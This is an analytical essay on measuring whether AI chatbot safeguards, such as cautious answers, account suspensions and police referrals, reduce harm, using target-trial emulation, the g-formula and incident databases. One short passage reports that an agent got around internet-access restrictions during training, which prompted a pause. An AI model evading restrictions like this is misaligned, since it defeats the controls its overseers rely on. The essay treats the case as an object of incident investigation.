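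Diabetes researchers have had to state such rules precisely. Their warning sign is A1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over recent months. In *Identification of the Joint Effect of a Dynamic Treatment Intervention*, Neugebauer, Schmittdiel and colleagues (2017) contrast two ways of asking when to start insulin. The static way compares starting 3, 6, 9 or 12 months from now. The other compares starting the first time A1c rises above 7%, 7.5%, 8% or 8.5%. They consider the second comparison more relevant because doctors decide that way.

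A rule of this kind also forbids intervening before the threshold is reached. *Evaluation of adaptive treatment strategies in an observational study* (2018) states that a patient whose A1c has not reached the threshold must not start the intensified treatment, so starting early breaks the rule just as starting late does. For accounts, the equivalent would be "suspend the first time the score reaches c, not before, and keep the account suspended". If reviewers suspended an account at 0.7 on a hunch, it doesn't follow the rule for c = 0.9, even if its score would have reached 0.9 a week later.

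Sofrygin, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Learning with Daily EHR Data*, applied the four A1c rules to the records of 51,179 patients. They estimated how much the cumulative risk of new or worsening albuminuria (protein in the urine that signals kidney damage) differed between two rules. Earlier intensification appeared to lower the risk in the long run. The researchers repeated the analysis with the records divided into steps of 90, 30, 15 and 5 days. With shorter steps, the estimates became much less precise and the evidence for the strictest threshold, 7%, became inconclusive.

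A rule's wording and its formula can easily disagree. In their wording, a patient intensifies treatment when A1c "reaches or drifts above" the threshold, but in their formula, a patient exactly at the threshold does not. The difference may matter little for a finely graded blood test, but if a risk score takes only ten values, a tenth of all accounts could be exactly at the threshold.

The rule is also incomplete without a measurement schedule. Neugebauer and colleagues note that two flawless trials of the same A1c rule could reach different but valid conclusions if one tested patients more often. Similarly, "suspend above 0.9" is a different strategy when a classifier scores every message than when it scores a weekly sample, because weekly scoring leaves a dangerous user active for several more days.

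### A target trial for one series

Epidemiologists make all of these choices explicit by writing down a target trial, the randomised trial they would run if they could, and then imitating it with the records they have. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes a 21-item checklist from 2025 for reporting each component of the trial and how researchers mapped it onto the data.

Suppose a company wants to know what its series adds to emergency action. Under the "full series", an account gets cautious answers from its first flag. Reviewers suspend it only if it gets a second flag, and they do so within seven days of that flag. Under "emergency only", the account gets ordinary answers and no suspension. As an exception under both strategies, reviewers act at once on imminent threats, because nobody would approve a trial that forbade this.

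| Component | In the trial | In the platform's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Accounts with a first conversation flagged for violence and no safeguard in the previous 180 days | The first such flag on each account, and a search of the enforcement log for the 180 days before it |
| Strategies | Full series, or emergency only | The answers the model really gave, all later flags, and the start and end of every suspension |
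| Assignment | A random draw at the first flag, with the result known to users and reviewers | No draw. The analyst works out which strategy each history fits and adjusts for what the reviewers knew |
| Time zero | The moment of the first flag | The timestamp of that flag, for suspended and unsuspended accounts alike |
| Follow-up | 90 days, or until the first serious harm, even if the account closes sooner | Activity ends when the account closes, so the rest has to come from outside |
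| Outcome | Serious harm by the owner, with or without the chatbot | Mostly absent, apart from cases that the police, victims or journalists bring to the company's attention |
| Estimand | 90-day risk if every eligible account followed the full series, minus the risk if every one followed emergency only | The same |
| Analysis | Compare the two randomised groups | The g-formula or inverse probability weighting, to make up for the missing draw |

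The first row includes a 180-day search because of a well-known failure in medical research. Hansford and colleagues recount how an observational study found less heart disease among women taking hormone therapy, while a later randomised trial found more. The observational study had included women who were already taking hormones when follow-up began, so women harmed early by the therapy were less likely to be included. Other researchers reanalysed the same data, comparing women who were just starting the therapy with women who were not, and found an increased risk similar to the trial's. An analysis of accounts that have already had cautious answers for a year would have the same defect, because users who reacted badly in the first month may have left or lost their accounts.

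Eligibility must not depend on anything that happens after time zero. In another of Hansford and colleagues' examples, a study of knee replacements included only patients who had answered a questionnaire 12 months after surgery. To get complete data, a company might similarly keep only accounts that were still active on day 90, but this would exclude nearly everyone it had banned by then.

Some accounts collect flags for months before anyone acts, so counting only the first flag wastes information. To study a cystic fibrosis drug in *Causal inference in survival analysis using longitudinal observational data*, Keogh, Gran and colleagues (2021) start a new imitation trial at successive clinic visits and admit every eligible patient who has not yet had the drug. A company could use later flags in the same way, starting a trial at each new flag and admitting any account still without a safeguard,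 provided the analysis allows for the same person appearing more than once.

Keogh and colleagues also prefer a difference in risk to the hazard ratio, which compares how fast the outcome occurs among people who have not had it yet. If one strategy works better than the other, the people in each group who are still free of the outcome on day 60 are no longer alike, so a ratio calculated among them is hard to interpret as an effect of the strategies. A difference in 90-day risk compares everyone who entered at time zero.

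### Time zero and the seven days of review

In a randomised trial, eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up coincide, but in platform logs they can be days apart. A suspended account has an obvious start date, the day of the suspension, while an unsuspended account has none. An analyst who chooses one ad hoc can make suspensions appear to have an effect when they have none.

Suppose 1,000 accounts are flagged on the same day, and each has a 1% chance per day of causing a first serious harm. By the end of day 5, about 49 accounts have caused harm, since 1,000 × (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 49. Reviewers then ban 475 of the other 951 at random and leave 476 alone. The ban has no effect, so over the next 25 days about 106 accounts in each group cause harm.

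The analyst now sorts all 1,000 accounts by whether they received a ban before doing any harm:

| | Accounts | Harm by day 30 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 475 | 106 | 22% |
| Not banned | 476 + 49 = 525 | 106 + 49 = 155 | 30% |

The ban has no effect, yet it appears to prevent a quarter of the harm. An account could enter the banned group only by staying harmless for five days, so all 49 early harms were counted in the other group. Epidemiologists call such a period immortal time because, in survival studies, patients counted as treated cannot have died during it. If the ban came after the full seven days allowed for review, 68 early harms would be misassigned instead of 49.

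The error can also make the same useless ban appear to increase harm. Companies usually ban a user when they learn of a crime, so all 49 accounts may have a ban in the log, dated after the harm. An analyst who sorts accounts by whether they were ever banned would then find 155 harms among 524 banned accounts (30%) and 106 among 476 others (22%). The analyst would correctly find no difference by comparing only the 951 accounts that were still harmless at the end of day 5 and counting harms from then on. But this comparison can't show what a faster review would have achieved, because it excludes the 49 cases that a faster review might have prevented.

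In medicine this mistake can reverse a conclusion. Hansford and colleagues describe work by Kuehne and others on a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An analysis that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, an apparent reduction of 44%. When the researchers imitated the design of an actual trial, the ratio was 1.12, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.28, which agreed with the trial's result. Such mistakes are common. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, report that 70% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies had at least one bias that the researchers had introduced through their design. (The 2026 article gives over 75%, apparently for the same sample.)

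Even when the clock starts at the flag, an account can follow more than one strategy at first. The rule "suspend within seven days" allows a grace period, during which an account can stay active without breaking the rule. If the owner of an active account does harm on day 3, the account has followed both "suspend within seven days" and "never suspend". It has to count under both, so analysts usually copy the account, with one copy for each strategy.

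An analyst also has to specify what happens during the seven days. Wanis, Sarvet and colleagues (2022), in *Grace periods in comparative effectiveness studies of sustained treatments*, consider two blood-pressure drugs under a rule that allows gaps of up to three months. In their extreme case, patients on one drug collect it every month, while patients on the other always wait until the last moment the rule allows. Both groups follow the rule, but the first takes far more medicine, so its drug could look better even if the two were equally potent.

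Suppose a company compares suspensions with formal warnings and allows seven days for either. If an automated system sends warnings within minutes but reviewers take six days to decide on a suspension, the comparison would partly measure the length of the review queue. Wanis and colleagues call a window like this a natural grace period, because people act within it as they normally would. Their alternative is to set the timing by chance. In a drug study, for example, a coin toss each month could decide whether a patient gets the drug, with the drug guaranteed once the longest permitted gap is over. Using a daily coin toss for both safeguards, with action guaranteed on day 7, would remove the difference in speed.

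Which version is better depends on the decision. The natural version suits a company that expects to keep its present reviewers and workload, since slow review is part of what it would be adopting. That estimate would go out of date if the company hired more reviewers. The coin-toss version is more useful for learning which safeguard works better when both arrive equally fast.

### Accuracy is a different estimand

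Companies already monitor the tools that produce their warning signs, but a chart showing that those tools perform well is not evidence that the safeguards work. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, argue that when a deployed system changes what happens next, anyone monitoring it must first state the causal quantity they want to track.

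One example is a model that predicts whether a patient leaving hospital will be readmitted unexpectedly within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high score can book an appointment five days after discharge. If the appointment keeps the patient out of hospital, the correct prediction is recorded as a false alarm. The same thing happens with the invented accounts. Among the 6,000 flagged accounts with ordinary answers, 28.8% end in harm, but 32% would have done so without any suspensions. More effective suspensions would make the flag appear to predict harm even less accurately.

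Feng and colleagues therefore define accuracy by potential outcomes, meaning how often the prediction would be right if every patient got the appointment, and how often if none did. They compare three criteria that a hospital could monitor:

- average accuracy stays above a set level, for positive and for negative predictions
- accuracy stays above a set level in each of several chosen subgroups
- predicted risks are not too extreme for any kind of patient

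Each of the three criteria can be checked with ordinary records or with data from randomised appointments, which gives six procedures. In simulations, the researchers made the model suddenly less accurate after 500 patients and recorded how soon each procedure raised an alarm. A seventh, naive procedure that ignored the doctors' reactions was the fastest when the change affected every patient, but among the slowest in some other cases. Of the procedures that allowed for the reactions, those based on the third criterion were consistently the best at detecting the change, although the statistic they track is harder to explain to a hospital than average accuracy. Randomised data helped only when the change affected patients with appointments. When it affected patients without them, the procedures using ordinary records were quicker, because doctors left most patients without an appointment and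 those records therefore contained more of the relevant data.

All three criteria concern the model's own accuracy. Feng and colleagues note that the whole system's effect on patients is a separate estimand that would need a different kind of randomisation.

### Restrictions and wrongly restricted users

Harm alone is a poor basis for choosing between strategies. In the invented data, suspension lowers everyone's risk by 4 points, so a company that looked only at harm would suspend all 20,000 accounts. The target trial should therefore also measure other outcomes, including how many restrictions each strategy requires and how many of them fall on people who posed no danger.

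For the invented accounts we can work out both:

| Strategy | Suspensions per 10,000 accounts | Suspended owners without harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
| Never suspend | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious answers, suspend if flagged | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary answers, suspend if flagged | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Always suspend | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Adding cautious answers to the rule "suspend if flagged" halves the number of harmless people who lose their accounts, because fewer of them escalate. A comparison of harm alone would not show this benefit. The number of suspensions depends on the strategy, so a company can't take it from last year's total, which reflects the safeguards in force then. The coin toss in the example makes this number easy to estimate, but estimating it from real records takes as much care as estimating harm.

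"Wrongly restricted" also needs a definition. In practice, intent isn't recorded, so the last column would be blank. One could instead count the people who would have done no harm if left alone. Of the 4,000 accounts suspended after cautious answers, 34% would have led to harm without the suspension. The other 2,640 suspensions were unnecessary in this sense, though many of those owners had harmful intent. A company can count successful appeals directly, but that figure leaves out everyone who didn't appeal.

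Days without access would be a better measure than the number of restrictions, because a 24-hour pause and a permanent closure each count as one restriction. A strategy that replaces closures with pauses may require more restrictions and still leave users without access for much less time. Neugebauer and colleagues treat frequent testing as a burden in itself on patients and health systems. The comparable burden here is the number of private conversations that employees have to read. If two strategies led to the same amount of harm, the one that needed fewer people to read fewer conversations would be preferable.

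## Which incident records can support an estimate?

In the target trial for the ChatGPT series, a company's logs could supply most of the data but little about what people did after losing their accounts. Public incident databases have the opposite gap. They consist of harms, with little about the accounts, warning signs and safeguards that came before. To estimate the effect of a series of safeguards, an analyst needs:

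- every account at risk, or a known random share of them, including accounts that never led to harm
- warning signs with dates
- safeguards with dates and the reasons for each decision
- harms, found in the same way whatever safeguard the account received

Records of harms alone are not enough to support an estimate. The 20,000 invented accounts led to 4,200 harms, of which 2,488 (59%) came from suspended accounts. If an archive held only those 4,200 cases, the 59% would be impossible to interpret, because readers would not know how many accounts the reviewers had suspended. The reviewers suspended half, so suspended accounts had a higher risk than the rest. If they had suspended 90%, the same 59% would mean that suspended accounts had about a sixth of the risk of the others.

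Dates matter because a log with only totals, such as "two flags, one suspension", doesn't show whether the second flag led to the suspension or came after it. The reasons for each decision matter too. Reviewers may treat two accounts with identical flags differently because they read something alarming in one of them, and a note of the reason may be the only record of what they read.

### Public incident databases

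The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection built mainly from news reports. The OECD runs a similar news-based monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count from either source depends on how readily people notice and report harm, how much they use AI systems, and how often harm occurs per use. If the count doubles, any of the three may have doubled. Separating the three requires usage data, which for most types of AI harm either don't exist or aren't public.

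A case study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how unstable the counts can be. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The search found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concern individuals and three concern safety tests. The other three are composites, one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users, and they probably account for nearly all of the increase. Treating the counts as a trend would suggest at least a five-thousandfold rise in one year, but Mengesha and colleagues use them only as a lower bound on harm.

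Neither database tracks the accounts that led to no harm, and an entry includes a safeguard only if a journalist or a company happened to mention it. The records therefore over-represent safeguard failures, since a safeguard that works usually leaves nothing to report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which mature high-risk industries collect routinely.

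*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recording safeguards. The registry contains 487 public reports about AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. It has fields for which safeguards were present and whether they worked, but for 390 of the records, the sources have no information about what the safeguards did. The researchers, whose employer sells security products for agents, make no claim about how well any safeguard works.

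Differences in how events become public can also look like an effect of autonomy in the registry. In the 336 records where a generative AI system took the action itself, someone suffered real harm in 8% of the cases involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers who had disclosed a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack, usually before it hurt anyone. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

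New reporting laws will not fill these gaps soon. Mengesha and colleagues describe the rules as of May 2026. The EU requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. These reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, again without public disclosure.

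### A check against mandatory reports

California is one of the few places where news-based records can be compared with mandatory ones. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, ICML, 2026) compares these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The study uses the level and trend of incidents to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first with the database and then with the mandatory reports.

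The two phases matched in 15.3% of 85 months, and 9.7% would have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Here, kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Part of this poor result follows from the method. In 46 of the 85 months the database had no incident, which put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The mandatory reports never produced that phase, so those months could not match. But even in the other 39 months, the phases matched only 13 times. The monthly counts are also weakly correlated (r = 0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late news reports, raises the correlation to 0.20 at most. Some disagreement is inevitable, because many collisions that a company has to report are too minor for the news. (There is also an error somewhere in the paper's dates. It gives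 the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months.)

A statistical test found five sudden shifts in the mandatory reports, the kind of change a safeguard might cause. Three of them have no counterpart in the database, so anyone using it to judge a safeguard would have missed them. Mileage also matters, because the number of incidents in the database stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024 while the number per million miles drifted downwards, although that decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

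Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn from the database by reading the reports. They identified three turning points this way: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. They acknowledge that these reflect changes in the number of cars on the road rather than in how dangerous each car was.

### Does internal monitoring improve compliance?

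Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) came closer to studying a safeguard in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and used automated analysis to search the reports for evidence that the organisations involved had met various legal and voluntary standards. One was Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release.

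Internal monitoring detected 24 of the incidents, and journalists, users, regulators and others outside the organisation detected the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of the first group (21 incidents) as compliant or partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the second (about 24 incidents). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). They write that internal monitoring is plausibly "a direct contributor" to better compliance and recommend that organisations start with it.

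They also caution that the internally detected group is small, that organisations which monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses many incidents that organisations found and fixed before anyone outside noticed. The 24 that became public may therefore come from unusually well-run organisations. The authors say their projection of what would happen if everyone monitored internally is not a causal estimate.

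Another problem is that their coding rule for compliance with Article 72 combined keywords about monitoring with the detection method. An incident detected by internal monitoring therefore already had some of the evidence needed to count as compliant. If the rule had used the detection method alone, the result would have been 100% against 0%, whatever the organisations had done. This overlap makes the 87.5% and 5.3% figures hard to interpret, and a larger sample would not help. A second comparison, with a voluntary US framework, gives a much smaller gap (95.8% against 58.1%), although monitoring is also part of that framework.

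The sample also begins four years before the EU adopted the Act, so for the early incidents "compliance" means doing what a later law would require. Because the study's outcome is compliance, even a flawless version would not show whether monitoring reduces harm. The study also excludes malicious misuse, which much of the ChatGPT safeguard series is meant to prevent.

### Developers' logs

A developer's own logs come closest to meeting the requirements:

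| Records | Everyone at risk | Dated warning signs | Dated safeguards, with reasons | Harms found the same way for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | No | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Agent Incident Registry | No | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| California's self-driving reports | Total miles only | No | No | Yes, for collisions |
| Developer's logs | Yes, as accounts | Yes | Yes, if reviewers write down their reasons | No, unless linked to outside records |

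A preliminary search found no study that applied the g-formula, inverse probability weighting or a marginal structural model to an AI developer's safeguard logs. Developers may have done such analyses without publishing them.

The last column is a problem even for a company with perfect logs, because safeguards change which harms it finds out about. An employee who reads an account's conversations will notice things that nobody would otherwise have noticed. After a ban, the company has no more conversations to read. If nobody records a harm that didn't happen, then

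recorded risk ratio = true risk ratio × (share of harms found with the safeguard ÷ share found without it)

Here are two invented examples, each comparing 10,000 accounts that received a safeguard with 10,000 similar accounts that did not:

| | True harms, with and without | Share the company finds | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review, which halves harm | 100 and 200 | 80% and 30% | 80 and 60 |
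| A ban, which has no effect | 200 and 200 | 10% and 50% | 20 and 100 |

Human review appears to raise harm by a third, and the ban, which does not reduce harm, appears to prevent 80% of it. Adjusting for warning signs would not correct either figure, because the accounts were alike to begin with.

Automated monitoring does not detect every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Technical faults occur on a company's own servers, so a chatbot company can detect them much more easily than it can learn that a user has attacked someone.

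Bans also affect the warning signs, because a suspended account can't produce another flag. A count of zero flags after a suspension therefore doesn't mean that the user's behaviour has improved, and an analyst who assumes it does will misjudge later decisions in the series.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police because the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", the company said, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the owner later opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British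 Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) cites police figures of eight people killed and about 25 injured. The 18-year-old then killed herself.

OpenAI learned of the second account only after her name became public, as its vice-president of global policy disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's existing system for recognizing banned users who return had failed to detect her. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered a media report alleging that she had used ChatGPT to discuss weapons and violence in the months before the attack. If some of that use came after June 2025, the ban did not end her access for long.

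In this case, the attack came at least 225 days after the ban, so a study of bans that followed each account for 90 days would record no harm, even with perfect information about what the owner did. A longer study that followed accounts instead of people could count the case twice as evidence in favour of bans, once for each account.

This case proves that a person can return after a ban without OpenAI noticing, and that someone below the threshold for a police referral can go on to kill. A single case can't show how often either happens. It also can't show whether the ban delayed the attack, made it more likely or had no effect, because nobody knows what she would have done if her first account had stayed open.

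*OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* also does not establish whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. In it, O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police today under its revised criteria. Judging those criteria would require data on all the accounts that reviewers considered about as alarming in 2025. Most of those accounts may have belonged to people who never attacked anyone, and they don't make the news. The AI Incident Database includes the letter in its entry on the shooting, so the public record contains a dated safeguard and a reason for this one account. That information is public because eight people died and the Canadian government demanded an explanation.

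Even OpenAI's full logs would have contained only some of the warning signs. CityNews reports that the gaming platform Roblox had also banned one of her accounts over a game that encouraged virtual shooting sprees, and that she had posted elsewhere about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters.

### Following people after a ban

An account is censored if observation stops before the outcome occurs or follow-up ends, as happens in a company's logs after a ban. None of the three ways to handle censored accounts works for an analyst who has only the company's logs.

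The analyst could record every suspended account as causing no harm. In the data set of 20,000 accounts, this would erase the 2,488 harms by owners of suspended accounts and make suspension look perfect. Dropping the suspended accounts would leave 10,000 that reviewers mostly considered safe. The third option is to treat each account as censored on the day of its suspension and use similar accounts that stayed open to estimate what would have happened next. This method is standard for patients who drop out of a medical study, but here it estimates the harm that would occur if nobody were suspended. The data would then contain no outcomes under suspension, so the analyst could not estimate the effect of suspending people.

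Outcome data therefore has to come from other sources, such as police and court records, death registers or user surveys. Matching accounts to these records requires reliably identifying each account's owner, getting legal permission and securing the cooperation of authorities in many countries. Matching also links accounts that belong to the same person, which would have prevented the double counting in the Tumbler Ridge example.

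Matching that misses some harms can still be useful if it misses the same share in each group. Suppose a safeguard halves harms from 200 to 100 per 10,000 accounts, and the analyst finds 60% of the harms in each group. The recorded numbers are 120 and 60, so the ratio is still correct, but the difference shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.6. False matches distort the ratio even when both groups have the same number of them. If 50 harmless people in each group are wrongly matched because they share a name and birth date with an offender, the recorded numbers become 170 and 110, and the safeguard appears to reduce harm by 35% instead of 50%.

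An estimate also depends on which outcome the study measures. A referral to the police makes an arrest more likely, even if the person is harmless. Counting arrests as harm could therefore make referrals appear to cause violence, and counting them as successes would make a company look better for reporting more people. Deaths and serious injuries are much rarer, but they are better measures because the authorities usually record them whether or not a chatbot company has sent a tip.

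### How many accounts are enough?

Suppose a safeguard reduces the 90-day risk of serious harm from 1 in 10,000 to 0.5 in 10,000. If p0 is the risk without the safeguard and p1 the risk with it, a simple comparison of two equal groups needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

accounts in each group. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which would wrongly report an effect one time in 20 if the safeguard did nothing. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real halving four times out of five. The result is about 470,000 accounts per group, with around 47 harms expected in one and 24 in the other.

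| Risk without the safeguard | Risk with it | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 3.5 million |
| 0.5 in 10,000 | 0.25 in 10,000 | 940,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |

The second row is for a safeguard that prevents a fifth of the harm, which may be more realistic than half. The third row also applies to the original safeguard when the analyst finds only half of the harms in each group, which doubles the number of accounts needed. These figures all assume that every account counts equally. An observational study usually has to weight some accounts more than others, which further increases the number of accounts needed.

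O'Leary writes that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. Cautious answers could reach many of them, so a study of that safeguard might be big enough. The later safeguards reach far fewer people. At the third-quarter rate of just over 200 police referrals, OpenAI would take almost 600 years to make 470,000. But the people it reports are presumably much more dangerous than the average user. If 10% of them would otherwise do serious harm and a referral halved that, 430 people per group would be enough, and OpenAI would make that many referrals in about half a year. It would be difficult to find another 430 people who seemed just as dangerous but whom OpenAI did not report.

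### Measures that cover a whole company

Some safeguards apply to everything a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its latest models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. The unit of analysis for these safeguards is the company, and only a handful of companies train such models.

With so few developers, even a perfect result is weak evidence that pauses reduce incidents. Suppose two of six developers pause, and those two then have the fewest incidents. There are 15 ways to choose two developers from six, so if pauses had no effect and the two were chosen at random, this result would still occur once in 15 times (6.7%). In practice, pauses are not random, because companies tend to pause after an unusually bad month. The next month would probably have been better even without a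 pause. A company may also improve its monitoring during the pause and find more incidents afterwards, even if fewer occur.

The methods in the next two sections need many units, so they can't help here. The alternative is to investigate individual cases, as aviation accident investigators do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says investigators would need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They would use these to trace a chain of causes from how the developer trained and set up the agent, through the task and the tools it had, to the mistake. Public databases seldom include this material because much of it is sensitive and reporting is voluntary.

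For the September pause, investigators could work out which route the agent had used and whether the company had closed it before training resumed. They could also test the same model in the same situation with and without the new restriction. That would show whether the restriction blocks this route, but not how many other incidents the pause prevented.

Even investigators with full access may be unable to determine what caused an incident. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had the training data, code and test results, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

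## How does the g-formula estimate harm under a chosen strategy?

With records of many accounts, an analyst can estimate how much harm would have followed if all of them had been under the same strategy. The g-formula, from Robins's 1986 paper on workers' deaths, does this in two steps. The analyst finds the risk of harm for each combination of safeguards and warning signs, and then averages those risks, giving each warning sign the frequency it would have under the strategy. (The g stands for "generalised".)

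### The three assumptions

The first assumption is consistency, which means that an account's observed outcome matches its potential outcome under the safeguards it received. Lin and colleagues require the same of warning signs, so an account that received cautious answers must show the flags it would have shown under any strategy that starts with cautious answers.

Sequential exchangeability requires that, among accounts with the same recorded history, which accounts get the next safeguard is unrelated to their potential outcomes. The invented data satisfy this condition at both decisions. Lin and colleagues point out that it would also hold in an experiment that randomised every decision with odds that depended on the history. No data can confirm that it holds in an observational study.

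The accounts that received both safeguards don't have to resemble those that received neither. In Shinozaki and Suzuki's invented cohort, the people exposed twice would have had a 69% risk without any exposure, compared with 39% for the people never exposed. Sequential exchangeability still holds, because people facing the same decision with the same history are comparable.

Positivity requires that, for every history that arises under the strategy, some accounts received the action that the strategy prescribes next. To evaluate "cautious answers, then suspend if flagged", an analyst needs accounts that received cautious answers, including flagged accounts that reviewers suspended and unflagged accounts that they left open. The invented data have 3,200 such flagged accounts and 4,800 such unflagged accounts. Unflagged accounts that reviewers suspended are irrelevant to this strategy.

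### Deriving the formula

The g-formula estimates E[Y(a0, a1)], the average risk if every account had early safeguard a0 and later safeguard a1. In the derivation, E means an average, P means a proportion, and a vertical bar means "among accounts with".

E[Y(a0, a1)] = E[Y(a0, a1) | A0 = a0]

By exchangeability at the first decision, the accounts that received a0 are typical of all accounts. Positivity guarantees that there are some.

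= Σ over l of E[Y(a0, a1) | A0 = a0, L1 = l] × P(L1 = l | A0 = a0)

This line is only arithmetic. The average for a group equals the averages for its flagged and unflagged parts, weighted by their sizes.

= Σ over l of E[Y(a0, a1) | A0 = a0, L1 = l, A1 = a1] × P(L1 = l | A0 = a0)

Exchangeability at the second decision means that the accounts that received a1 are representative of all accounts with the same answers and flag status. Positivity again guarantees that such accounts exist.

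= Σ over l of E[Y | A0 = a0, L1 = l, A1 = a1] × P(L1 = l | A0 = a0)

Consistency allows the analyst to replace the potential outcome with the observed one. Everything in the last line can be read from the records.

For a dynamic strategy, a1 depends on l. Under "suspend if flagged", a1 is 1 in the term for flagged accounts and 0 in the term for unflagged ones. The first line then requires a slightly stronger assumption, because flags now determine which accounts lose access. The accounts that received a0 must be typical of all accounts in the flags they would get as well as in their risk.

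Shinozaki and Suzuki include a causal diagram in which only the second of these holds, because an unrecorded factor influences both the first exposure and the later sign. This can happen in the earlier example, where a company introduced cautious answers first in countries with a more sensitive flagging tool. If country does not affect harm, the formula still gives the correct risk for "always suspend" and "never suspend". For "suspend if flagged", it would assume too many flags and therefore too many suspensions.

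### The invented accounts

Take the static strategy of cautious answers followed by suspension for everyone. Of the 10,000 accounts with cautious answers, 60% had no flag and 40% had one. Among those that reviewers suspended, the risk was 10% without a flag and 30% with one. The estimate is

(0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 30%) = 6% + 12% = 18%

Under the dynamic strategy "cautious answers, then suspend if flagged", the unflagged accounts stay open, and the risk for open, unflagged accounts with cautious answers was 14%. The flagged accounts are the same as before, so the estimate is

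(0.6 × 14%) + (0.4 × 30%) = 8.4% + 12% = 20.4%

The same calculation gives the other four results:

| Strategy | Harm by day 90 | Accounts suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 24.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary answers, suspend everyone | 20.0% | 100% |
| Cautious answers, suspend nobody | 22.0% | 0% |
| Both safeguards for everyone | 18.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary answers, suspend if flagged | 21.6% | 60% |
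| Cautious answers, suspend if flagged | 20.4% | 40% |

All six are the true values, which we can confirm from the process that generated the accounts.

The last two rows are probably the most useful to a company. If it already suspends flagged accounts, adding cautious answers would reduce harm from 21.6% to 20.4% and cut suspensions by a third.

In the table, suspending everyone after cautious answers prevents 400 harms per 10,000 accounts, and suspending only the flagged ones prevents 160. Both strategies take 25 suspensions to prevent one harm, because the example assumes that suspension lowers every account's risk by the same 4 percentage points. The flag therefore doesn't help the company choose whom to suspend. If suspension halved each account's risk instead, it would prevent far more harm among flagged accounts.

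### How the weights differ

The crude comparison, the comparison within flag levels and the g-formula all start from the same risks. For accounts with neither safeguard these are 12% without a flag and 32% with one, and for accounts with both they are 10% and 30%. The three methods differ only in the share of accounts they treat as flagged:

| Method | Flagged share and risk with neither | Flagged share and risk with both | Difference |
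|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 27%, giving 17.5% | 73%, giving 24.5% | +7.1 points |
| Within flag levels, averaged | 50%, giving 22% | 50%, giving 20% | −2 points |
| G-formula | 60%, giving 24% | 40%, giving 18% | −6 points |

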